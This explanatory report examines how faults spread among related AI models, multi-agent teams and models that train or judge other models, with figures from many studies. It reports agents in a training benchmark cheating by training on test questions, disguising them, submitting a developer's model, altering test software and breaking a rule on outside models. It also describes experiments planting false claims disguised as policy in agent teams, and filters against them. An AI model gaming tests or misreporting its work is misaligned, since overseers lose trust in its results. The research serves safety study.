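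Architecture is also only a rough guide to ancestry. A company can use a published design and train its own weights from scratch, so some pairs with the same architecture share no weights, and the 7.6 points probably understate the effect of sharing them. Some pairs were much closer. When both were wrong, Llama 3.2 90B, which handles images as well as text, gave the same answer as Llama 3.1 70B 97% of the time, and Kim and colleagues think it was based on the 70B model. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them, so a firm that buys models from two suppliers can't assume they are independent.

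### Ancestry, data and accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether models make more similar mistakes as they get better. Accurate models agree more often simply because they are both right more often, so the researchers corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

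The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. Independent models score 0. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

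Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. Similarity increased with accuracy, including in all 14 subjects of one of the two tests. They compared only models from different developers to reduce the influence of common ancestry, but one company can build on another's model. Their list includes Nvidia's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, for example, whose name suggests a Mistral parent. But a few such cases are unlikely to explain a trend across so many models.

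The questions that better models still got wrong were harder, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason those models looked more alike, because similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. Similarity rose more steeply with capability among instruction-tuned models than among base models, possibly because developers use similar instruction data.

A small comparison using two Falcon 3 models helps separate the effect of shared training data from that of inherited weights. One model is a transformer and the other uses Mamba, a design so different that neither can be an ordinary fine-tuned copy of the other. Before instruction tuning, the Falcon Mamba model was more similar to the Falcon transformer (0.062) than to Llama (0.017) or Mistral (0.011), presumably because the two Falcon models had similar training data or methods. After instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer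 was more similar to Llama (0.173) and Mistral (0.158) than to the Falcon Mamba model (0.111). With so few models, this result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that similar fine-tuning makes models more alike, whatever their ancestry.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested the effect of shared data more directly, with much simpler models. They used census records to train three models, one to predict whether people had a job, one their income relative to the poverty line, and one whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from different random samples. The researchers then divided the share of people all three models got wrong by the share expected if their errors were independent. For example, if each model fails 10% of people, independent errors would mean that all three fail the same 0.1%.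 If all three actually fail 1%, the ratio is 10.

Across three data sets, training the models on the same records usually raised this ratio. The models' individual error rates hardly changed, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the difference.

Sharing a parent had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues made models that recognised earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built from a shared parent, CLIP, which had learned from a much larger collection of images. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's broader training protected its children from them. Among the children of both CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, those with only a new final layer shared more failures than those whose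 weights had all been fine-tuned. However, one method that changed only 0.08% of RoBERTa's weights led to about as many shared failures as full fine-tuning, so the proportion of unchanged weights doesn't reliably predict how many failures models will share.

For ordinary mistakes on test questions, shared data and rising accuracy seem to matter at least as much as shared ancestry, and switching to another company's model removes only part of the problem. Ancestry probably matters much more for a model's peculiar faults. For example, the adversarial prompts that Tan and colleagues found on Llama 2 7B and its descendant Vicuna often worked on other children of Llama 2 7B but hardly ever on children of the separately trained 13B model. A backdoor planted in one model would also be unlikely to appear in an unrelated one.

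A system that created its own specialists might combine all these causes. It could easily give every child the same parent, data and training recipe, whereas developers on Hugging Face make these choices separately. No study has yet measured how many faults such a system's children would share.

### The same person rejected by every system

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term borrows from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a shock like that disease. Firms that all adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even when it is more accurate than each firm's previous method.

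Suppose a strong candidate applies to two firms whose recruiters each recognise strong candidates 70% of the time, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them recognises the candidate is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. If both firms switch to the same algorithm, which recognises strong candidates 80% of the time, each firm gets better at recognising them. But the algorithm makes the same decision about the candidate at both firms, so the chance that at least one firm recognises the candidate falls to 80%.

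Bommasani and colleagues apply the term monoculture more broadly, to systems that share parts such as training data or a base model. Their main concern is that every system may fail the same person. A rejected job applicant can usually try elsewhere, but that helps little if every employer screens applications with a similar model. They mention that 700 companies used hiring software from one provider, HireVue, in 2021, though firms may adapt such software or combine it with other evidence.

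In the census experiments, shared failures were much more noticeable for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1. An audit that compared only groups' average error rates could therefore miss someone whom every model failed.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market using 60 real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none. When the firms used a mixture of models, about 20% still got none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable and would also have been rejected by sensible recruiters. Choosing all the models from one company, or using only each company's latest model, excluded slightly more people than the mixture did, but far fewer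 than using a single model everywhere.

Monoculture can also help some applicants. In a second simulation, 30 firms each had one vacancy, so the number of people hired was fixed. When all the firms used the same model, successful applicants tended to get several offers and could choose among them, so on average they ended up at firms they liked more than the people hired when firms chose independently did. But this average leaves out everyone who wasn't hired. Applying to more firms also helped less with a shared model. People who applied to 30 firms were only about twice as likely to find a job as those who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms made independent random choices.

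The firms did worst when they shared one randomly chosen model, hiring fewer of the applicants human raters considered best. They did better with the latest model from each company than with a random mixture of models, even though the latest models were more alike. So more variety isn't always worth the loss in accuracy.

### One repair for many children

Sharing a parent also has an advantage. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, an improvement to something that many people share benefits all of them. A fault that ten assistants inherit from a common parent needs only one investigation, while ten independent faults may need ten. Somebody is also more likely to notice the shared fault if a thousand firms are using the parent's children. But the repair will help them all only if several other conditions are met.

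The firm that notices the fault has to recognise that it came from the parent and tell the parent's developer. This is harder if the documentation is poor or the child is several steps removed from the parent. The developer then has to get the repair to the other children. If they are sub-agents, or products that send each request to the parent over the internet, replacing the parent changes all of them at once. But a fine-tuned copy has its own weights, which stay the same when the developer repairs the original. Its owner has to remake it from the repaired parent or correct it separately. A LoRA adapter can be attached to the repaired parent, but it was trained to work with the old weights and would need testing. If a child learned the fault from examples its parent generated, somebody also has to replace those examples and retrain the child.

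Developers often don't know who has copied their models. Laufer and colleagues could trace only relationships recorded on Hugging Face, where a firm's private assistant wouldn't appear. Old versions can also stay in circulation for a long time. Longpre and colleagues had to discount many downloads of models from before 2023 because outdated software was still fetching them automatically, usually without anyone really using them.

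The repair also has to keep working after each child's own fine-tuning, which later sections consider, and it mustn't introduce a new fault, which would spread just as widely. Even a good repair has to reach nearly every firm. If all 1,000 purchasing assistants have inherited the fault and 90% of firms install the repair, 100 assistants remain faulty, ten times as many as independent faults would typically cause. Reducing that number to ten would require 99% of firms to install the repair.

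## How does an error spread among sub-agents that work together?

Sub-agents that share a task read each other's work. One agent can therefore build on another's mistake, even if no other agent would have made that mistake.

Suppose a parent agent splits the work on a large order among four sub-agents. One finds suppliers, one compares prices, one checks contracts and one writes the recommendation. The supplier agent misreads a web page and reports that Acme delivers in two days instead of twelve. The others read this in its message or in a shared notes file and rank Acme first. Their roles make the mistake harder to catch, because the contract checker looks only at contracts and the writer accepts the figure because it came from the agent responsible for suppliers.

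None of this changes any weights. A fault from training is stored in the child's weights and can reappear every time the child runs, but the two-day delivery time exists only in the text the agents read. It disappears at the end of the run if the developer discards that text. It lasts longer if the team saves it in a file for later runs, or if a developer trains a model on records of the run.

### Ten steps in a row

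Suppose a task has ten steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%

If a checker catches and corrects half of the mistakes at each step, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of success rises to 0.975¹⁰, or 78%.

A checker made from the same model as the worker may share its blind spots, since even models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Suppose the checker can't recognise three of every five mistakes and catches half of the others. It then lowers the error rate only from 5% to 4%, and the chance of success is 0.96¹⁰, or 66%. The table shows the effect of adding more checkers of each kind, if each one catches half of the remaining mistakes it can recognise.

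| | No checker | One checker | Two checkers | Many checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blind spot | 60% | 78% | 88% | close to 100% |
| Shared blind spot | 60% | 66% | 70% | at most 74% |

A firm could easily overestimate the second kind of checker. If it tests the checker on planted mistakes that happen to lie outside the blind spot, it will measure a catch rate of 50%, although the checker catches 20% of mistakes in real work.

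*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a general upper limit on the failure rate of agents working on separate subtasks. If their errors are independent and any uncaught error makes the whole task fail, a team of n agents is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent. Without a checker, the ten-step task fails 40% of the time, eight times the 5% failure rate of a single step.

### Following a planted error

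In a real team, agents may also repeat a mistake and build on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked this process using a harmless notice, plausible but outdated, that a data source had moved. They put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it.

The researchers tested six software frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents in each team, including a reviewer. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents form a chain, and each reads the work done before its turn. In LangGraph and CrewAI, they form a star, in which a manager hands out tasks and collects the results. In AutoGen and CAMEL, they form a mesh, in which all the agents read one shared conversation.

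In the chains, the notice spread one agent at a time. In the stars, it spread abruptly once the manager had adopted it, and in LangGraph most of the team had adopted it by the second message. In the meshes, it spread within three messages. By the end, every agent, including the reviewers, had adopted the notice in five of the six frameworks. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had adopted it.

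Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation similar to those used for epidemics:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − Π(1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the error at step t. The first term covers agents that already have the error, which they drop with probability δ at each step. The second covers agents that don't have it. The number β is the chance that a message from an agent with the error passes it on, and the product Π runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads.

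To estimate β and δ, the researchers used teams of five agents and replaced the notice with a random codeword. In a mesh, β was 0.37, so an agent that reads one other agent repeating the codeword has a 37% chance of repeating it too. If it reads four agents repeating it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. In a chain, β was 0.92, but each agent had only one other agent to copy from, so the codeword could advance by only one agent per round. After five rounds, it had reached an average of 92% of agents in the chain and 98% in the mesh.

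This experiment measured how readily agents copy text. The codeword wasn't false, so the agents had no reason to drop it, and the estimates of δ, which were never above 0.025, don't show that agents almost never recover from an error. Agents may well be more careful with a claim that they can recognise as wrong.

The paper also derives an early-warning rule from the equation. A small error should grow if β · ρ is greater than δ, where ρ (the spectral radius of the network) measures how strongly the layout feeds messages back to agents that have already spoken. For five agents, ρ is 4 in a mesh, 2 in a star and 0 in a one-way chain. The rule therefore predicts no growth in a chain, but the codeword reached nearly every agent in one, so a low value doesn't show that a chain is safe.

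In a star, an error spreads much further when it starts with the manager than when it starts with a worker. When Xie and colleagues gave the tracer to the manager, it spread to the whole team in both frameworks. When they gave it to a worker, its spread averaged 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A false delivery time in the parent's instructions to the purchasing team would therefore be much more dangerous than the same mistake in one sub-agent's report.

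### Claims that agents can't check

The outdated notice was more likely to spread than most errors, because developers train models to follow their standing instructions. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it reached the team's final output. A plainly worded claim got into fewer than 12% of the outputs in every setting except MetaGPT on mathematical problems, where it got into 46.7%.

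But when the researchers presented the claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it reached 85–100% of final outputs in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. Warnings about an invented security threat worked nearly as well. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star layout, yet the disguised claims succeeded far more often in LangGraph, so the layout alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a team is.

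Ordinary factual mistakes can become less common as agents pass work along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B write on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines, blockchain and the Roman Empire. Each model after the first received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The researchers split the answers into individual claims, compared them with reference facts, and combined the result with a judge model's assessment to give a hallucination score from 0 (best) to 1.

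The amplification factor is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's. In 250 runs with two agents, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.84. In 250 runs with three agents, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.64. Errors shrank in both cases, and they shrank more in the longer chain.

Some of this improvement probably came from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs and Llama always went third. GPT-5.3 had the highest hallucination score of the three models and Llama the lowest, so the score might have fallen even if Llama had ignored everything it read.

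The researchers also varied the order of the models, which helps to separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it answered alone. When it came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on which of the other models went first. It therefore scored about a fifth lower after reading two other models' answers, which suggests that part of the reduction was real.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, made 19% less wrong, left 21% as false as before, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. In nearly 4% of cases, it damaged or needlessly removed a claim that had been right. Factual accuracy fell slightly over the three-agent chain, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model that could look up documents was more accurate than the chain, although it had a higher hallucination score. An agent can evidently lower its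 hallucination score partly by saying less.

Damage to correct work would also lower the chance of success in the ten-step example. If the checker without a blind spot catches half of the mistakes but also spoils 1% of the correct steps, the chance of success is 70% instead of 78%. If it spoils more than about 2.6% of them, the task is more likely to succeed without the checker.

Average hallucination scores also varied by topic, from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes. These averages include every agent's answers, so we can't tell from them whether errors grew on some topics and shrank on others. Jamshidi and colleagues also planned chains of five and seven agents but report no results for them, so it is unclear whether the improvement would continue in longer chains.

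The two papers used different measures, but their results are easy to reconcile. A model with some knowledge of biology can correct another model's mistake about photosynthesis. It can't tell from memory whether a particular firm has moved its data, so it has to rely on the message or look for outside evidence. In the purchasing team, the other agents might well reject a claim that steel is made from wood, but they would probably accept a two-day delivery time, especially if it came with a statement that the purchasing department had confirmed it.

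### Does a coordinator contain errors?

A coordinator that checks every sub-agent's work seems like a safeguard against spreading errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study gave each arrangement the same total computing budget and the same six sets of tasks, which included financial analysis, web research and programming.

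Agents in the independent teams worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. The centralised teams had a coordinator, while agents in the decentralised teams debated one another. The hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

The paper claims that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. It defines these figures as a measure of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the records of each run. They are not ratios of error rates, and they couldn't be ratios of failed tasks, since a single agent already failed 53.4% of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* nevertheless quotes both figures beside its theorem about the probability of failure.

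The table compares the paper's amplification figures with the share of tasks each arrangement completed. The third column shows the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Relative failure rate | The paper's amplification figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
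| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent teams clearly did worst, but they failed only about 18% more often than a single agent. Teams with a coordinator did about as well as a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the failure rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's, which is higher than their average completion rates imply for every layout except the independent one.

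The amplification figure is also hard to interpret. It is supposed to reflect coordination failures, yet it is highest for agents that never communicate, and the paper records no coordination failures among them. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the figure by itself did not significantly predict team performance.

The kinds of mistake the teams made are better evidence that a coordinator helps. In 24.1% of cases, agents working independently overlooked something already established, compared with 8.3% under a coordinator. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. But in 12.4% of cases, agents in hybrid teams misunderstood messages, disagreed about who should do what, or lost track of the current state of the work, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

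Whether a team helps depends heavily on the task. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another searches the news, and centralised teams completed 63.1% of the tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before, centralised teams completed 28.2% of the tasks, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object, while the teams divided these steps among different agents and used much of their budget on messages.

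A coordinator is useful when it can compare separate pieces of work, but it can't fix the problems that come from giving a team an unsuitable task. It is also the worst place for an error to start, as the tests with LangGraph and CrewAI showed.

### Reviewers and filters

Adding a reviewer made little difference in Xie's first experiment. The reviewers had no reliable evidence that the notice was outdated, and another agent's confident message may have made the notice more convincing. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that this problem gets worse with larger models, because they write more persuasive justifications and the other agents defer to them. It reports nearly complete agreement and very little correction in teams of large models, while smaller models stayed more independent. This can't be a general rule, since the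 large models in Jamshidi's experiment corrected or weakened more than half of the claims they received.

A reviewer built on a different model might catch some errors that the first model would miss. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger members. But many of these teams paired a strong model with a weak one, so the results are poor evidence of whether two equally good models would catch each other's mistakes.

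Xie and colleagues propose a filter that checks every message before the next agent reads it. A language model first splits the message into individual claims, and a smaller model compares each one with claims the filter has already confirmed. The filter lets through any claim that follows from the confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the filter returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite the message.

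Most new claims do neither, and the filter has three modes for handling them. The fast mode passes them on with a warning that they are unverified. The balanced mode looks up claims from influential agents, such as a manager, in a knowledge base. The strict mode looks up claims from all agents.

The researchers tested the filter in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, using the plain false claims and both disguised versions. The table gives the averages. A clean output does not contain the false claim, and the last two columns cover only outputs that were both clean and usable.

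| Safeguard | Clean outputs | Clean and usable | Tokens per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, an existing message guard | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

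Self-review did badly because it failed against the disguised claims, where it kept only 1–19% of outputs clean. An agent that reviews its own message has the same weights as the author and has read the same false claim, so this is an extreme case of a shared blind spot. The last two safeguards stopped many false claims but usually also stopped the team from finishing its work.

Strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens as fast mode but keeps only 5 percentage points more of the outputs clean. For routine orders, a firm would probably choose fast mode. Strict mode makes more sense for a large contract, where one wrong figure could cost far more than the extra computation.

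Much of the benefit came from the filter's power to block messages. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking, only 3.1% of outputs were clean, and the system used more tokens than any other partial version they tested. A reviewer agent that can only comment may fail for the same reason, since the other agents can keep using the claim.

The filter did worse than its average in some cases. In LangGraph, the fast mode kept only 58.3% of outputs clean when the claim was presented as company policy. The simulated attackers also never changed their methods in response to the filter. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, so the filter had a suitable reference to consult. A purchasing team might have nothing similar for Acme's current delivery times, and internal checking could not make up for that.

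### Errors that outlive the run

All these experiments used small teams with roles chosen by people. Xie's teams had three to five agents, and the largest in Kim and Gu's study had nine. No agent created specialists that then created others, and no experiment followed errors from one run to the next. The experiments therefore cover only a small part of what would happen in a system that built and ran its own teams.

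Saved notes could make the purchasing team's mistake last much longer. Suppose the team writes "Acme delivers in two days" in a supplier file, and a new team reads the file the following week. The new agents have the same weights but no record of the web page that the first agent misread. If they use the figure in ten more reports, a later agent might find all ten and treat them as independent confirmation. Correcting one report would achieve little, because the next team would still read the wrong figure in the file.

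## What happens when the parent also runs the training and marks the results?

In most of the experiments so far, people chose the training data, set the goal and tested the child. If the parent model does all this, one fault can affect every stage. A parent with a bias towards Acme may choose training examples that favour Acme, count each purchase from Acme as a success, and write a test in which Acme is the right answer.

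Suppose the test has 100 questions, ten of which ask the child to choose among ten equally good suppliers, and the parent's answer key lists Acme as correct for all ten. An unbiased child picks Acme about once and loses about nine points, while a child that always picks Acme loses none. If the parent trains several children and keeps the highest scorer, it will tend to keep a biased one, and the bias will look like an improvement in the test results.

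### How well do agents train other models?

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve four small base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, on seven tests, including competition mathematics, programming, creative writing and health advice. For each combination of model and test, an agent had ten hours, one data-centre processor and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the test software or submitting a different model. Another language model checked for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

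In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score of four models from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions of those models averaged 51.1%. Much of the agent's improvement may have come from teaching the models to answer in the expected format, since they reached 18.1% without the agent's training when the researchers showed them a few examples.

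Agents sometimes did better than the developers on a narrow task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of calling software tools, compared with 67% for Google's version. But Google was making a general assistant, while the agent had only one test to prepare for.

Newer agents have closed much more of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a team of agents, all running GLM-5.2, that takes ideas from more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for other recent agents on a later version of the benchmark. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the untrained model and the developers' version each agent closed.

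| Agent | Models and tests | Untrained | Trained by the agent | Developers' version | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four models, seven tests | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four models, seven tests | 7.5 | 36.2 | 51.1 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer | Four models, seven tests | 7.5 | 39.0 | 51.1 | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3-4B, six tests | 15.5 | 50.8 | 61.2 | 77% |
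| Claude Fable 5.1 | Qwen3-4B, six tests | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 83% |

The last two rows cover only one base model and leave out the tool-calling test, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Results also varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. The model that Fable 5.1 trained beat the developers' version in writing, health advice and programming, but scored only 25.3% in competition mathematics, compared with 53.3% for the developers' version. In the March version of the benchmark, a language model graded the writing and health answers. If one still does, two of those three wins depend partly on a model's subjective grading.

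A structured workflow can also help. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, gave agents set procedures for preparing data, training, evaluation, and planning the next attempt. For example, the agent had to check the test's format before preparing examples, do a small trial run before a long one, and read 15 randomly chosen test answers afterwards. The average score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4 and from 12.1 to 19.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The gain with GPT-5.4 could be partly due to chance, because repeated runs with that model in Rank's study had a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

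The procedures seem to depend on one another. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, removing only the training procedures lowered the score from 32.6 to 20.2, below the 26.7 that the agent reached with no procedures. The workflow also requires the agent to decide whether a poor result came from the data, the training or the way the model was prompted. An agent that doesn't recognise a preference for Acme as a fault has no reason to correct it.

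These scores come from tests with small models and are weak evidence of how much of a company's own model development AI now leads. Developers report on this themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That is a judgement about the models' capability, not a measure of how much work they do, and it predates GPT-6 Astra.

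### Where the training examples come from

The agents in Rank's study mostly collected existing public data and trained the base models on finished answers. When an agent works this way, its biases can reach the trained model only through its choice of what data to use and what to discard. They can do so more directly when the agent writes examples itself or decides which of two answers is better.

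Yu and colleagues counted these actions in their agents' records. With the full workflow, the agents wrote new training examples 22 times and built pairs of better and worse answers 44 times. Without the data procedures, the counts were 4 and 32. Agents with the full workflow read existing data far more often, 725 times. But the procedures that people designed to improve the data also led the agents to write more of it, which gives the agents' biases more chances to reach the child.

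An agent can also bring in another parent without anyone knowing. Rank and colleagues gave agents access to OpenAI's models for marking some of the tests and forbade any other use. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this rule, failed for hours to train a model that was good at creative writing, and then had an OpenAI model write training examples. The researchers think the rule was by then no longer in the text the agent could see. If nobody had read the records, the child could have inherited faults from a parent nobody knew about.

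Agents also tend to stick to one approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analysed 1,338 runs, in which agents trained a model 3.8 times on average and reliably improved on the base model. But according to *TrainExplorer*, agents in Claude Code had a strategy switch rate of only 9.5%, compared with 37.5% for its own system. *Athanor* (2026) reports that a team of agents converged on a single training dataset. If many firms use agents built on the same model, the firms' child models could share faults from the same data, even if they started from different base models.

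### Agents that exploit the test

Agents in Rank's study generally acknowledged the rules, but the model that checked their work reported 23 violations by five agents. Some agents trained their models on the test questions, either openly or after disguising them as new examples. Others studied the marking rules or the questions a model had failed, and wrote training examples to match. One agent couldn't train a working model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent changed the test software to raise its score.

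Claude Opus 4.6 had both the best average score and the most reported violations, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score and no reported violations, so capability can't fully explain the difference. The checking model may also have missed some violations or reported violations in runs that had none.

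This kind of cheating could hide an inherited fault even if the agent is only trying to raise the score. Suppose a firm tests for supplier bias with 50 questions, and the agent adds those questions to the training data with fair answers. The child may then pass because it has memorised the answers, but still favour Acme in real orders. In PostTrainBench, people set the tests and rules and arranged a separate check. A parent in charge of the whole process could also decide what counts as a violation.

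### Judges that favour their own students

A parent can overrate its child without breaking any rules. Preference leakage happens when a judge gives a model higher marks because that model was trained on text written by the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the students' answers to other questions in pairs.

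The researchers compared how often a student won when its own teacher judged with how often it won when the other student's teacher did:

leakage = (win rate with own teacher − average of both win rates) / average of both win rates

If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other student's teacher is, the average is 50% and the leakage is 20%. The published score is the average leakage for the two students.

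With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, leakage was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% for Mistral and 21.9% for Qwen. But with GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so every large score involved Gemini. The measure also can't distinguish a judge that overrates its own student from one that underrates the other judge's student.

The bias extended to less closely related models. Li and colleagues used a model trained on the judge's answers to write the training data for a new student. Leakage was 19.3% when this model answered the original prompts again and 22.3% when it answered new ones, so judges favoured their students' students nearly as much as their own students. Leakage fell to 8.9% when the judge was instead a different model from the same series as the teacher, and to 2.8% when the judge was from an older series.

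Part of the leakage came from style. When the researchers rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do so was right 82.4% of the time when choosing among three students. Asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is therefore a poor test of its independence. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics.

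An invented example shows how leakage can hide a fault. A firm compares a new purchasing assistant with its old one on 100 questions. On 20 of them, the new assistant wrongly steers the user to Acme, and a fair judge would prefer the old one. The two are equally good on the other 80, so each would win 40. The new assistant would therefore lose 60 to 40.

Suppose the judge is the parent that wrote the new assistant's training examples. It favours the familiar style, choosing the new assistant in 60% of the pairs it would otherwise rate as equal. That gives the new assistant 48 wins on the 80 ordinary questions. If the judge marks the Acme answers as bad, the new assistant still loses, but only by 48 to 52. If the judge shares the bias, it rates those answers as equal to the others and gives the new assistant 12 of the 20. The new assistant then wins by 60 to 40, and the firm replaces its existing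 product with a worse one.

### Passing on a trait through scores alone

The reward that apparently encouraged OpenAI's goblins favoured words visible in the answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge can pass a preference to a student when the text is unrelated to that preference and the student never reads anything the judge wrote.

The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. The judge in the main experiment was another copy of the student's model, which the researchers had instructed or fine-tuned to love a particular animal. Its score for a list was the logarithm of the probability that it gave to that list. The student wrote eight lists for each prompt, and training compared their scores:

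advantage = (score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training then made lists with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Lists that broke the format or contained the animals' names got the lowest score in their group.

This training changes a student whichever animal the judge favours. Kim and Choi therefore paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favoured a different animal. For example, if one judge favoured sloths and the other lemurs, they measured how much each student's preference for sloths over lemurs had changed, then took half the difference between the two changes.

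The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student broke the format too often. In 18 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. Six of those 18 used only numbers. When the researchers also trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores, in two combinations, the transfer disappeared, although the students changed just as much in other ways. This is good evidence that the difference between the judges' scores had carried the preference.

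Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages:

1. **Emission:** the judge's preference affects its scores. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and some animals made judges favour larger numbers.
2. **Absorption:** the lists the judge favours are ones that also move this particular student towards the animal when they become more likely.
3. **Transfer:** these small changes add up over 80 training steps instead of cancelling out.
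4. **Behaviour:** the new preference reaches the student's answers.

The second stage explains why the same scores can affect two students differently. For each list, let d be how much more the sloth judge favours it than the lemur judge does, and let k be how strongly learning that list would move the student towards sloths. The first training step changes the preference roughly in proportion to

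Σ d · k

Suppose d is 1 for one list and −1 for another. If k is 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the sum is 0.2 and the student moves towards sloths. If a different student has the two k values swapped, the sum is −0.2 and that student moves towards lemurs.

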